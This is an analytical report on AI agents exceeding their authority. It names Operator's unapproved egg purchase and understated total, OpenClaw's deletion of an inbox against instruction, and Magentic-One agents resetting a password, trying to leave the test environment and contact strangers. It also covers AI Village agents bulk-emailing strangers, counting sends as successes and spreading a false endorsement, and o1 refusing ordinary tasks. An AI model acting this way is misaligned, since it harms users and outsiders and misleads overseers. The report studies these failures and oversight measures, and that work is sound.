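Willison noted that the launch version of Operator frequently asked for confirmation before continuing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gathered from the demonstration and other reports that it sometimes asked for verification several times, and pointed out that this reduces the time a user saves. According to Futurism's *Then what's the point?*, a Bloomberg reporter got Operator to have ice cream delivered, but only with some "guidance and permission". These launch-week reports cover only a handful of tasks, so they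 can't establish how often Operator asked for confirmation overall.

Cutting needless interruptions usually means missing more dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures on this tradeoff for Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, which works mostly through typed commands. A quick filter that errs toward caution blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second, more careful check reduced the needless blocks to 0.4%, but the misses rose to 17%. The 17% is approximate because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions, all real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted.

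OpenAI later advised developers on how agents can ask users fewer questions without missing the important ones. Its 2026 guide recommends doing all the safe work first and asking immediately before the risky step, and suggests grouping several well-defined risky actions into one question. Deletions and payments always need a fresh confirmation, but permission in the original request is enough for logging in or uploading files. Typing sensitive data into a form counts as sending it, so the agent has to ask earlier than Operator's 2025 prompt required. Confirmations should also explain the action and its risk, which matters because the user has to find any error.

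### Users who approve without reading

OpenAI's 90% figure implies a very attentive user. If Operator asks for confirmation 92% of the time, and confirmations alone remove 90% of the risk, the user must catch about 98% of the errors they are asked to confirm (0.90 divided by 0.92). OpenAI didn't say how it arrived at 90%, and asking may have helped in other ways, for example if Operator noticed an error while describing its next action. But no recent study has found that people catch close to 98% of such errors.

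Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to approval requests after seeing too many of them. The largest test of it is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

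Fatigue seems to explain the decline over a session but only part of the problem, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since the same article announces an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands.

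Anthropic's usage data is weaker evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, and a careful reader would approve most of them too. The plans that Claude sometimes presents before starting work are a better test, and users reject 39% of them. People apparently do read when a question comes up rarely and concerns something they care about. Operator's questions were more like these plans, because they were about orders and emails, were in plain English, and a typical errand would need only a few.

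In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), programmers described the same habit. They reported growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. Refusing one action also doesn't tell an agent which others the user would refuse. One programmer had refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the programmer could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit.

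Some users turn off an agent's requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

Users can still miss errors when they are better informed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking a computer-use agent's work. When participants had a detailed list of the agent's steps with summaries, they overlooked small errors that had a large effect. A wrong date on a medication reminder is an error of this kind. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* reports a more encouraging result, that supervision made people less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of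 16 tasks. However, they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and the browser window.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who are probably the closest match to Operator users. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40% of those seven (96 of 238 decisions). About a third let the assistant buy a $25 airport lounge pass, and about a fifth let it post publicly that they were traveling.

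Fatigue doesn't easily explain Yan's results. In another group, an AI reviewer showed participants only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven that went too far. This group had fewer questions to answer but approved slightly more of the seven, 46%. A third group set their own rules in advance, mostly chose "ask", and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The session took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to get tired.

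Some of those approvals may have been sincere. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had requested a call. If the intended scope is whatever the user would accept, the call was arguably within it, and approving it was not an error. Yan's 40% therefore includes both people who weren't paying attention and people who found the extra action useful. Approvals of Anthropic's dangerous commands are harder to explain by usefulness.

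These studies give a rough idea of how much the 90% depends on the user. The table uses OpenAI's figures of 5 serious errors per 100 tasks and 92% recall, and varies only the share of errors that the user catches when asked. Two of those shares come from studies of other agents and other kinds of error, so the results are only illustrative.

| Errors the user catches when asked | Serious errors per 100 tasks | Serious errors per year at three tasks a day |
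|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4 | 4 |
| 60%, as in Yan's approve-everything group | 2.3 | 25 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 4.4 | 48 |
| None | 5.0 | 55 |

With a perfectly attentive user, the only remaining errors are those where Operator failed to ask for confirmation, and better recall would remove them. With the other users, most of the remaining errors are ones the user misses after Operator asks, so raising recall from 92% to 100% would help only a little. For a user who catches 60% of the errors Operator asks about, it would lower the yearly total from about 25 to about 22.

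Anthropic has concluded that people shouldn't review every action themselves. It made automated review the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. For high-stakes changes to live systems, it still recommends that users check Claude's actions.

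## Operator's unrequested purchase of eggs

In early February 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI released Operator, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood. It bought a dozen on his credit card for $31.43 without asking him to approve the purchase, unlike in the studies of approval fatigue, where people were asked and gave the wrong answer. Nearly everything outsiders know about the purchase comes from Fowler's column, *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), but OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake, so the central fact is undisputed.

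### How a search became an order

Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have ..." and gave it his address. Operator needed his logins to search grocery delivery services, so he supplied them. His credit cards were saved with those services, so the logins also gave Operator a way to pay. Fowler writes that he didn't think about this at the time.

Operator first found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it moved its search to Instacart. It sent him no messages while it worked, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got an alert from his credit card app that he had just bought something on Instacart. The errand took under ten minutes, and the eggs later arrived at his door.

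The minimum order may explain the switch. Fowler had asked for one dozen eggs, but at $5.99 a carton he would have needed four to reach Mercato's $20 minimum. Operator may therefore have looked for a shop that would deliver a single dozen, and the Instacart eggs could have been the cheapest it found. Four dozen from Mercato would have cost $23.96 before fees, so they might still have been cheaper than the one dozen it bought.

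### The bill

Fowler reconstructed the charges afterwards:

| Charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| One dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| Total | $31.43 |

The eggs alone cost more than twice the Mercato price, but they made up only 42% of the total. Customers can normally choose whether to tip or pay for faster delivery, so Operator either selected both charges or left them in place after the checkout page had preselected them. It is unclear from Fowler's column which happened. Operator did decline an Instacart membership.

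Operator told Fowler about the purchase only after making it, and it gave the total as $19.68, which is $11.75 too low. Fowler thought that Instacart's checkout screen probably obscured some of the fees. That can't be the whole explanation, because no combination of the charges he listed adds up to $19.68. If Operator's total included the eggs, the other charges in it came to $6.49, and the closest combination is $6.25, for the tip, the priority fee and the bag. Perhaps the page showed an estimate that later changed, or Operator misread a number.

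The wrong total would have mattered even if Operator had followed its instructions. If it had asked, for example, "Shall I place this order for $19.68?", it would have been asking Fowler to approve about 63% of what his card was charged. He would presumably have refused because he had just seen eggs for $5.99, but a user with no other price to compare might have agreed.

### The rule and OpenAI's reply

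OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's approval before making this purchase. The launch announcement, in a passage that Futurism quoted, gave submitting an order as an example of an action that needs approval. The system prompt that Willison posted also required approval before a purchase, though not before adding items to a cart. Operator could therefore fill the cart and open the checkout page without consulting Fowler, and it broke the rules only when it placed the order.

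The confirmation step was the only Operator safeguard that could have stopped the purchase. Fowler had a saved card, so he never had to take over to enter payment details. Watch mode evidently didn't cover Instacart, since Operator carried on after he left. Operator also wouldn't refuse to buy groceries.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other cases. It had good reason to expect them, since Operator had asked for confirmation in only 92% of the cases that called for it in OpenAI's pre-release test. The company said it had already begun tightening the confirmation requirements and improving detection of ambiguous situations in which Operator should ask by default. It did not explain what had gone wrong in Fowler's case.

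Fowler wrote that Operator "actively broke out of safety guardrails", which seems too strong. The model itself apparently decided when to ask the user for confirmation, so it had no guardrail to break out of. Failing to ask is less dramatic but harder to notice, because nothing appears on the screen.

### Why Operator placed the order

Nobody has published the text Operator wrote as it worked, so outsiders can only compare the possible explanations with the facts in Fowler's column.

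Fowler's request was ambiguous. "Find" can mean "get", as in the Leeds hotel example, and someone who gives a delivery address and asks for eggs "I can have delivered" might well want eggs delivered. The AI Incident Database summarizes the request as a price comparison, but his wording was less clear than that. A model could reasonably have inferred that he would want to order at some point. But OpenAI's rule also applied to actions the user had clearly requested, as in its email deletion example, so the ambiguity could explain why Operator went to the checkout but not why it didn't ask Fowler first.

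Fowler's message about Mercato probably matters more. Shops often show delivery and service fees only at checkout, so an agent looking for the final price has to fill the cart and open the page with the button that places the order. Fowler had approved doing that on one site, and he still wanted to know the total, so it was sensible for Operator to do the same on the next. The message may also have made a purchase seem closer to what he wanted. He had first asked about one dozen and then allowed several in the cart, and a model that tracked the conversation loosely could have mistaken permission to add eggs for permission to buy them. Operator's instructions explicitly distinguished the two, so if this happened, the model misapplied a rule it had been given.

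It is also possible that Operator misread the page. Fowler saw it misinterpret what was in its browser several times that week. When he asked it to find a cheaper plan on his Comcast account, it reported one for $13 a month. The page actually offered a plan that cost $13 less than the $68 he was paying, but Operator had missed the minus sign. It also got a date wrong on a calendar, and OpenAI told Fowler that it was working on the model's perception. An agent that makes such errors could click "Place order" by mistake, taking it for a button that leads to a summary of the fees.

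Two details suggest that Operator meant to place the order. It declined the membership, so it read at least one offer correctly and recognized that Fowler hadn't asked for it. It also reported the purchase afterwards. If it had only meant to look at the total, its next screenshot would have shown a completed order, and it would probably have mentioned the mistake. Fowler was trying to find out what had happened and doesn't record it doing so. This is fairly weak evidence, because models of that period often failed to notice their own errors.

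OpenAI's reply also suggests that Operator misjudged its permission rather than misread a button. The company promised stricter confirmations and better handling of ambiguity during transactions, which fit the first explanation better. Most likely, Fowler's request and his message about Mercato brought Operator to the checkout, and it overreached by treating the order as part of the job. Fowler and OpenAI both report that it skipped the confirmation that would have corrected this, but its reasons for doing so are a guess.

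OpenAI could have tested whether Fowler's earlier permission to add eggs made Operator more likely to buy them without approval. It could have rerun Operator from the Instacart checkout page, keeping Fowler's message about adding eggs in the history for half of the runs and removing it for the other half. A much higher rate of unapproved orders with the message present would have shown that the permission had this effect. If the rates were equal, the most likely cause would be the wording of the original request or the page itself.

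### Whether Fowler brought it on himself

A skeptical reader might blame Fowler for the purchase, since he gave an experimental agent his logins, had a card on file and then left the room. OpenAI was selling Operator as a research preview, and AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* quotes Yash Kumar, who worked on it, conceding that "it also fails miserably at a lot of things." In AARP's separate tests, Operator got as far as being ready to buy groceries, a laptop and flights, but the writer took fewer risks than Fowler and never supplied the credentials and payment details it needed to finish.

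This is sound practical advice. Fowler could have removed his saved cards, or at least stayed to watch. But Operator needed his logins to search, so he couldn't have withheld them and still gotten his answer. And, as with Copilot's permissions for whole apps, giving access to an account doesn't specify what the user wants done there. Someone who lent an assistant a shop password to check prices would not expect the assistant to buy anything.

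Futurism's complaint that the confirmation rule prevents users from leaving Operator to work alone is weaker. The rule makes leaving fairly safe if Operator follows it, because the agent waits at the checkout for an answer and an absent user loses only time. OpenAI seems to have designed the product on the same assumption, since it required users to be present only on sensitive sites such as email and banking.

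Staying to watch might not have helped much either. Fowler would have had to notice that Operator was on the last page before ordering, then take control before the next click. Until that click, an agent that is about to buy looks the same as one that is visiting checkout pages only to read prices. But the harm was small and visible. The card alert came within minutes, and Fowler himself called the purchase a relatively low-stakes failure.

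### What OpenAI changed

On May 23, 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model behind Operator with one based on its reasoning model o3. It then reran the confirmation test from January. The new version asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that needed it, up from 92%. OpenAI wrote that Operator "now confirms in 100%" of the financial transactions in the test set, which implies that the original had missed some. It did not publish the original's score on purchases or mention the egg purchase.

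Later products went through similar tests:

| Agent or model | Date | Asked when a confirmation was due | Asked before financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92% | Not published |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% |

The last row comes from a new version of the test that scores financial transactions separately, so its 94% covers general confirmations and is only loosely comparable with the other rows. The general figures have barely changed in over a year. In July 2025, OpenAI reported 92.1% for the o3 version of Operator and 90.8% for the original, which makes the improvement between them 1.3 points rather than two.

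The perfect scores on payments are more impressive, but their strength as evidence depends on how many payments the test contained. If the January set of 607 tasks had been spread evenly over its 20 categories, about 30 would have been financial. An agent that asks for confirmation all 30 times could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Later scores of 1.00 may also have been rounded up from as low as 0.995, which would allow up to 5,000 unconfirmed purchases in a million.

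The test set may also contain few unrequested purchases. To cover a case like Fowler's, it would need tasks in which the user wants only a price and the agent can use a saved card. OpenAI has not said whether the set includes any such tasks.

When OpenAI made the May change, it kept the version for outside developers on GPT-4o, so agents that other companies had built on that version did not get the improved model.

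OpenAI made a larger change in March 2026. Until then, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it had trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It now trains the model to follow a policy written in the system message, which combines OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions with a part that developers can make stricter or more lenient. If a case like Fowler's exposes a gap, OpenAI can edit the text without retraining the model. In tests on payments, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.00 and GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, scored 0.99. OpenAI said it could also let users adjust the policy but was not yet doing so.

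OpenAI's 2026 developer guide calls for a new confirmation before every payment and counts only direct instructions from the user as permission, so Instacart's checkout page could not authorize anything. The guide covers the egg purchase well, but so did the rule in January 2025. The bigger change is in where OpenAI wants the rule enforced.

The latest edition of the guide is for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI now asks developers to build controls into both their software and the model's instructions, and to keep users in control of purchases. It recommends setting cost limits, which could have blocked a $31 order from an agent with a $10 budget. It also recommends checking what happened instead of relying on the model's final answer, which would have caught the $19.68.

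Outside controls matter more with Astra because OpenAI prefers that it write short scripts, and one script can contain many clicks. A script could add eggs to a cart and submit the order in a single step, with no screenshot in between. A developer who checks for approval only between steps would find out after the order was submitted. The software that runs the script has to detect the payment and stop there.

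### Comet and OpenClaw

In August 2025, Guardio, a company that sells protection against scams, tested whether Perplexity's AI browser Comet would buy from a fake shop. The researchers built an imitation Walmart site with a single prompt to an AI website builder, opened it in Comet and typed "Buy me an Apple Watch". Guardio's *Scamlexity* reports that Comet put a watch in the cart, filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In other runs it treated the site as suspicious and refused, or stopped and left the checkout to the user. Guardio gives no counts, so the results show that Comet could buy without asking, but not how often it did. Unlike Fowler, the testers had asked for a purchase, so the failure was paying a fraudulent seller without giving the user a last chance to spot the fraud. Guardio had also staged the deception, which puts the case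 near the edge of what counts as an unintended action, although the shop's page contained no hidden instructions for the agent. Comet used an ordinary shop page in a browser, but it read the page's HTML directly and did not depend on screenshots as Operator did. Reading the page more accurately would not have helped, because the clues that the shop was fake were on the page and Comet apparently ignored them as irrelevant to buying a watch.

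The agent that deleted a Meta researcher's email in February 2026 worked through typed commands rather than the screen. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". Willison reproduced her posts with a description of her screenshots, which show OpenClaw running commands against Gmail, one of them labeled "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Yue told it to stop three times from her phone, then ran to the computer and killed the processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue's explanation is that her large inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent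 shortens its own history to make room, and that her instruction was lost. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which is consistent with this, though she also wondered whether she had missed one of the "be proactive" instructions she had tried to remove. Compaction probably doesn't explain the egg purchase, because Operator's rule was in its system prompt, while Yue's was only in the chat, and the errand took less than ten minutes. In Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, commenters point out that OpenClaw has a built-in response to the plain message "stop", but each of Yue's orders contained other words. Afterwards the agent apologized and wrote her rule into its memory file, which survives compaction, though the model still has to obey it.

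## Agents that contacted strangers: Magentic-One and the AI Village

Fowler and Yue each chose to run an agent and bore the consequences when it went wrong. An agent that sends messages can also cause problems for people who never chose to run one. In 2024 Microsoft Research's Magentic-One tried to get help from outsiders while working on test questions, and failed partly because it had no way to reach them. The agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI models run their own computers, could send email. In December 2025 they emailed thank-you notes to strangers, including the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious.

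### How Magentic-One divides its work

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of five agents that work together on one task. The Orchestrator plans and gives orders but cannot use web pages itself. The WebSurfer operates a browser, the FileSurfer opens documents, the Coder writes programs and the ComputerTerminal runs them. The researchers compare this to a technical support call, where the person who knows what to do has to tell someone else how to do it. For each order, the WebSurfer takes one action, such as clicking a button, and returns a new screenshot and a written description.

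The Orchestrator starts by writing down what it knows, what it needs to look up, some educated guesses and a plan. Before each order, it answers five questions:

1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What should that agent do?

If the team is looping or stalled, the Orchestrator adds one to a counter. Once the count passes two, it stops, works out what may have gone wrong and writes a new plan. This gets the team out of dead ends, but none of the five questions concerns whether the user would accept the next step. The team has to come up with another plan even if it has run out of acceptable options.

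Fourney and colleagues tested the system between August and October 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for most of the agents. Two of their three benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench, consist of questions that have short, checkable answers and often require research on the live web. In the third, WebArena, agents work on synthetic websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. With GPT-4o as its only model, the system completed about a third of the tasks on GAIA and WebArena, so it must have gotten stuck fairly often.

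### What the agents did when they got stuck

During Magentic-One's development, a configuration error kept its agents from logging in to one of the WebArena sites. They kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, and then they tried to reset its password.

The researchers had told the agents how to log in, so the first attempts were clearly within the intended scope. The password reset looks like overreach, because the agents had permission to use the account but not to change it. On a real account, the reset could have locked out the owner. The repeated logins are a more ordinary failure. When the researchers had GPT-4o label the errors in the team's logs, the most common label was for repeating actions that weren't working.

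Some agents also tried to leave the test environment for the real Reddit. WebArena's tasks call its forum Reddit, but the forum runs on software called Postmill and contains posts copied from Reddit. These agents noticed the difference. Going to the real site was arguably the more accurate reading of the instruction, but some WebArena tasks involve posting comments, which would have gone to real people there. The researchers added a note to the prompt explaining what Postmill was.

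In a handful of cases, the agents tried to get help from people. They tried to post on social media and to email textbook authors, and once they drafted a freedom-of-information request to a government body. Fourney and colleagues don't say which tasks led to this. A person with the same question might well email the author and get an answer. Contacting people made less sense for a system with perhaps 25 minutes per task, since US federal agencies have 20 working days to answer an information request.

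GAIA grades only the final answer, so an agent that got it by emailing a textbook author would have scored the same as one that found it in a library catalog, if the reply had arrived in time. The benchmark rewards resourcefulness, much of which is harmless. When the researchers removed the FileSurfer to measure its contribution, for example, the other agents looked for an online PDF viewer instead. Emailing an author is a similar workaround, but it takes up another person's time.

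The three benchmarks together contain 1,491 tasks. Even if the team attempted each task only once, a handful of recruiting attempts would be well under 1% of runs. But the researchers give no exact count, and agents probably have less reason to ask for help on a benchmark of answerable questions than in real work.

### What stopped them

According to Fourney and colleagues, every attempt to recruit people failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, because a human observer stopped them, or both. Network restrictions kept them off the real Reddit. The agents also seem to have stopped trying to recruit people once the researchers told them not to.

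The agents did not hold back on their own, although they were cautious about some other things. They correctly refused to solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out software, but accepted cookie notices and terms of service without consulting anyone. When the researchers tried OpenAI's o1 model on WebArena, it refused 26% of the tasks on a site for managing code projects. One refused task was to create a group with three named members, which is much less risky than writing to a government.

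The researchers recommended least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires. They also wanted agents to recognize actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending emails, submitting forms and deleting files, and to pause for human input before taking them. Microsoft later released Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent for studying this kind of human oversight.

### The AI Village and its holiday goal

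The AI Village gives its agents much more access. The nonprofit Sage has run it every weekday since April 1, 2025. In *How the AI Village works*, co-creator Adam Binksmith writes that each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access and a Google account that includes Gmail. The agents share a group chat and can install whatever they like. The staff set a goal, usually on Mondays, and then send perhaps one to four messages over the rest of the week, because they want to see what the agents do by themselves.

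On December 22, 2025, Binksmith gave ten agents a goal for the holidays. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), on the project's website, includes the full text. The agents were to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can" for a variety of people by the end of the week. An act counted only if they got "confirmation that the act of kindness is appreciated". Binksmith also advised them to split up and try different approaches.

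The agents divided the work within minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in the AI community, Claude Opus 4.5 would email maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs on GitHub, where programmers share code.

### How Claude found and emailed Rob Pike

Pike helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the internet. On Christmas Day, Opus 4.5 chose him as its third recipient of the morning, after the programming-language designers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum. The Village publishes its agents' logs, and Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness*, used them to reconstruct what happened (times are in UTC):

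1. By 18:37, Opus had found Pike's address and typed it into Gmail, but its session ended before it could write anything else.
2. By 18:39, in a new session, it had added the subject line.
3. By 18:42, it had typed six paragraphs about Pike's career.
4. By 18:43, it had clicked Send, seen Gmail's "Message sent" notice and checked that its count of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59.

The email address came from GitHub. Users can hide theirs on their profile, but each change they make to a project's code can still include it, and adding ".patch" to the change's URL shows it. Opus had worked this out by Christmas Eve.

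This email can't have been a slip, because Opus had to restart three times to finish it and each time noted exactly which parts were missing. The notes that Willison published carefully track whether the message had been sent but contain nothing about whether Pike would want it.

The message reached Pike at 5:43 a.m., which, given the time difference, must have been December 26 where he was, though it began "On this Christmas Day". He posted a screenshot on the social network Bluesky and swore at whoever was responsible. He was angry about the AI industry's spending and its effects on the planet and society, and about getting thanks from its machines for writing simpler software. "I can't remember the last time I was this angry," he wrote. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, got a similar note from Haiku 4.5 and responded with a sarcastic open letter, *Thanks AI!*

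### How many other emails went out

The number of unsolicited emails is uncertain. AI Digest's account of the week refers to "hundreds", but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the account, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. On the first day, Opus sent 11 and Haiku sent 24. The agents had logged 118 "verified" acts of kindness by the end of Christmas Eve and 157 by the end of Christmas Day. It is unclear whether these totals cover all ten agents or include anything besides emails, so "well over a hundred" is a safer description than "hundreds".

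The agents called an email "verified" once they had confirmed that it had gone out, but Binksmith had asked for confirmation that the recipient appreciated it. By Christmas Day they had one such reply, from a woman with a chair-caning business in Canada, so under the goal's rules their score was about 1 rather than 157. Willison found that GPT-5.2 had emailed an educational nonprofit called the Carpentries with "no reply needed" in the subject line, so the email could not have counted if the recipients had followed that instruction.

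Two recipients complained. Dan Abramov, a well-known web developer, asked the agent that wrote to him to tell the whole Village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'". Van Rossum wrote, "Stop." The agents probably read both complaints on December 26, because one agent commented that they validated Binksmith's "new policy", which he announced that day. AI Digest's account gives the time as 18:10 on Christmas Day, which would mean that Opus emailed Pike half an hour after reading them. That time is probably wrong, because Opus did not write to van Rossum until 18:28.

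### Email as a workaround and email as the task

Both sets of agents contacted strangers, or tried to, without anyone suggesting it. For Magentic-One, this was a detour from its task. The researchers had asked it a question, and few people would expect an agent to petition the government for the answer. This was a clear case of overreach, and a well-timed confirmation request would have prevented it, because the researchers would have said no.

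The Village's emails are harder to classify. Binksmith had asked for as many acts of kindness as possible, and a thank-you note to a stranger is ordinarily an act of kindness. If the intended scope is whatever the user would accept, most of the emails may have been within it. The staff let them continue for four days. Binksmith later said that people reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted, which suggests that he would have approved at least some of the emails if an agent had asked him first.

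Asking the user to confirm an action protects the user but not a recipient such as Pike, who isn't consulted. Operator's system prompt required approval before sending a message. If Binksmith had approved every email under such a rule, the agents would have complied with it and Pike would still have received the email.

The agents' access made the biggest difference to the outcome. Magentic-One had no email account, so it never reached any textbook authors. The Village's agents had accounts but at first lacked the skill to reach people with them. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, a 2026 post by the project's team, reports that early agents were generally too inept to contact people even when their goal required it, and that this changed in the fall of 2025. Agents that couldn't find a working address in November could get one from GitHub by Christmas.

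### Whether the agents or the organizers were at fault

Willison blames the organizers. He expects models to make mistakes, but he objects to letting them send unsolicited email without human review, because deciding to take up a stranger's time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision". The goal supports his view, since an agent that has to collect proof of appreciation from as many people as possible will have to contact a lot of people.

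The organizers also had a warning. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published that November, describes how four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks while pursuing goals of reducing global poverty and creating a popular puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. AI Digest's timeline mentions a campaign of more than 120 emails for the puzzle game. Binksmith conceded to Willison, "In retrospect, we probably should have made this prompt change sooner."

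In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the project's own review of the year, Tekofsky gives more weight to the agents' part. Tekofsky writes that the spam incident "happened without human prompting", which is true in the sense that nobody told the agents to use email. Gemini 3 Pro had started on bug fixes, and the review mentions agents that answered requests from viewers and gave technical support. These were also acts of kindness, and in the case of the requests someone had asked for help. But Tekofsky accepts that the organizers could have foreseen the spam, though not how severe it would be.

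The best evidence against the agents is that they ignored half of the goal. Binksmith had asked for wonderful acts that people appreciated, and his rule alone should have prevented a bulk mailing. After 35 emails and almost no response on the first day, an agent applying that rule would have concluded that the approach wasn't working. Instead, the agents replaced the rule with one they could satisfy by showing that they had sent the emails. Opus also got around GitHub's privacy setting, though it used publicly available information.

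The agents could evidently reason about consent when someone raised it. Within an hour of getting the new rule, they were writing a "consent-centric" guide to kindness, with a decision tree. They may have already known why strangers might object and failed to apply that knowledge, or they may have written enthusiastically about whatever the latest instruction was, as they had about email.

The organizers seem more responsible for strangers getting email, and the agents for how long it went on and for counting it as a success. Rerunning the week with fresh memories and without "as many" in the goal would test this. If the agents still sent bulk thank-you notes, the wording would not be the main cause. Tekofsky warns against generalizing from a single run, because the Village has only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, and another copy might behave differently.

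The emails were signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and many people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. Willison saw comments from readers who were outraged that the company would send them.

### What it costs people who never agreed

Some commenters thought the reaction was absurd. On the forum Hacker News, benatkin wrote that relatives had sent more meaningless emails and asked how a thank-you note could count as affecting someone without consent. Another commenter replied that it wasn't a thank-you note, because nobody had decided to thank Pike.

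Binksmith called the time wasted "pretty minimal", and measured in hours he is right. If each recipient took a minute to read and delete the message, 157 emails would have taken about two and a half hours in total. Hawking reported in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that Binksmith also defended the project, on the grounds that it is valuable to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

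Besides losing time, recipients who wanted to complain or give the agents the confirmation they needed had to do it in public. A notice at the bottom of Pike's email warned that the project publishes all conversations with the agent by default.

The earlier emails may have done more harm, though they got less attention. The Claude agents had built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and offered it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, turned down two of the agents. Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Opus 4.1, which had a rejection from Heifer in its notes, then told other charities that Heifer was using the tool around the world. Staff at those charities could have acted on this false endorsement. Tekofsky mentions a similar problem during another goal, when AI Village staff stepped in because the agents were unintentionally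 misleading an experiment's volunteers about payment and ethics approval.

Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* points out that Pike himself designed Mark V. Shaney, an early program that posted computer-generated text to an online discussion group for single people, many of whom took it for a person. The Village's agents at least identified themselves as AI, but Opus wrote to an individual at an address it had looked up, while Mark V. Shaney posted to a public forum that people could ignore.

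One note is trivial, but many can fill an inbox. The security expert Bruce Schneier reports two such messages in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One came from an agent whose operator had given it 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its three rules covered borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents and claiming to be human, but not bothering strangers. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, describes a sharp rise in flattering, individually written promotional emails that he is sure come from AI. Those are a different problem, because the people behind them presumably wanted them sent, but neither recipients nor spam filters can easily tell the two kinds apart. The Philadelphia police, who received a false tip from a Claude model, had not agreed to deal with an agent either, but they had to take the tip seriously.

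### The new rules

On December 26, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and the team added the rule to the agents' prompt. About half an hour later, he also told them not to comment or propose code changes on GitHub, which they had just chosen as their next act of kindness. The agents then built a web form where people could ask for help, and spent the afternoon checking Gmail for his permission to launch it. He had not replied by the end of the day.

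Willison at first thought that telling the agents not to email people was a poor fix, since the organizers could have shut off the agents' Gmail accounts. He changed his mind because the agents control a whole computer with a browser, so an agent without Gmail could register for a free email account elsewhere. The organizers would have needed the instruction even if they had shut off the accounts. Shutting them off would have added some protection, but only Magentic-One's combination of restricted network access and human observers comes close to a hard limit.

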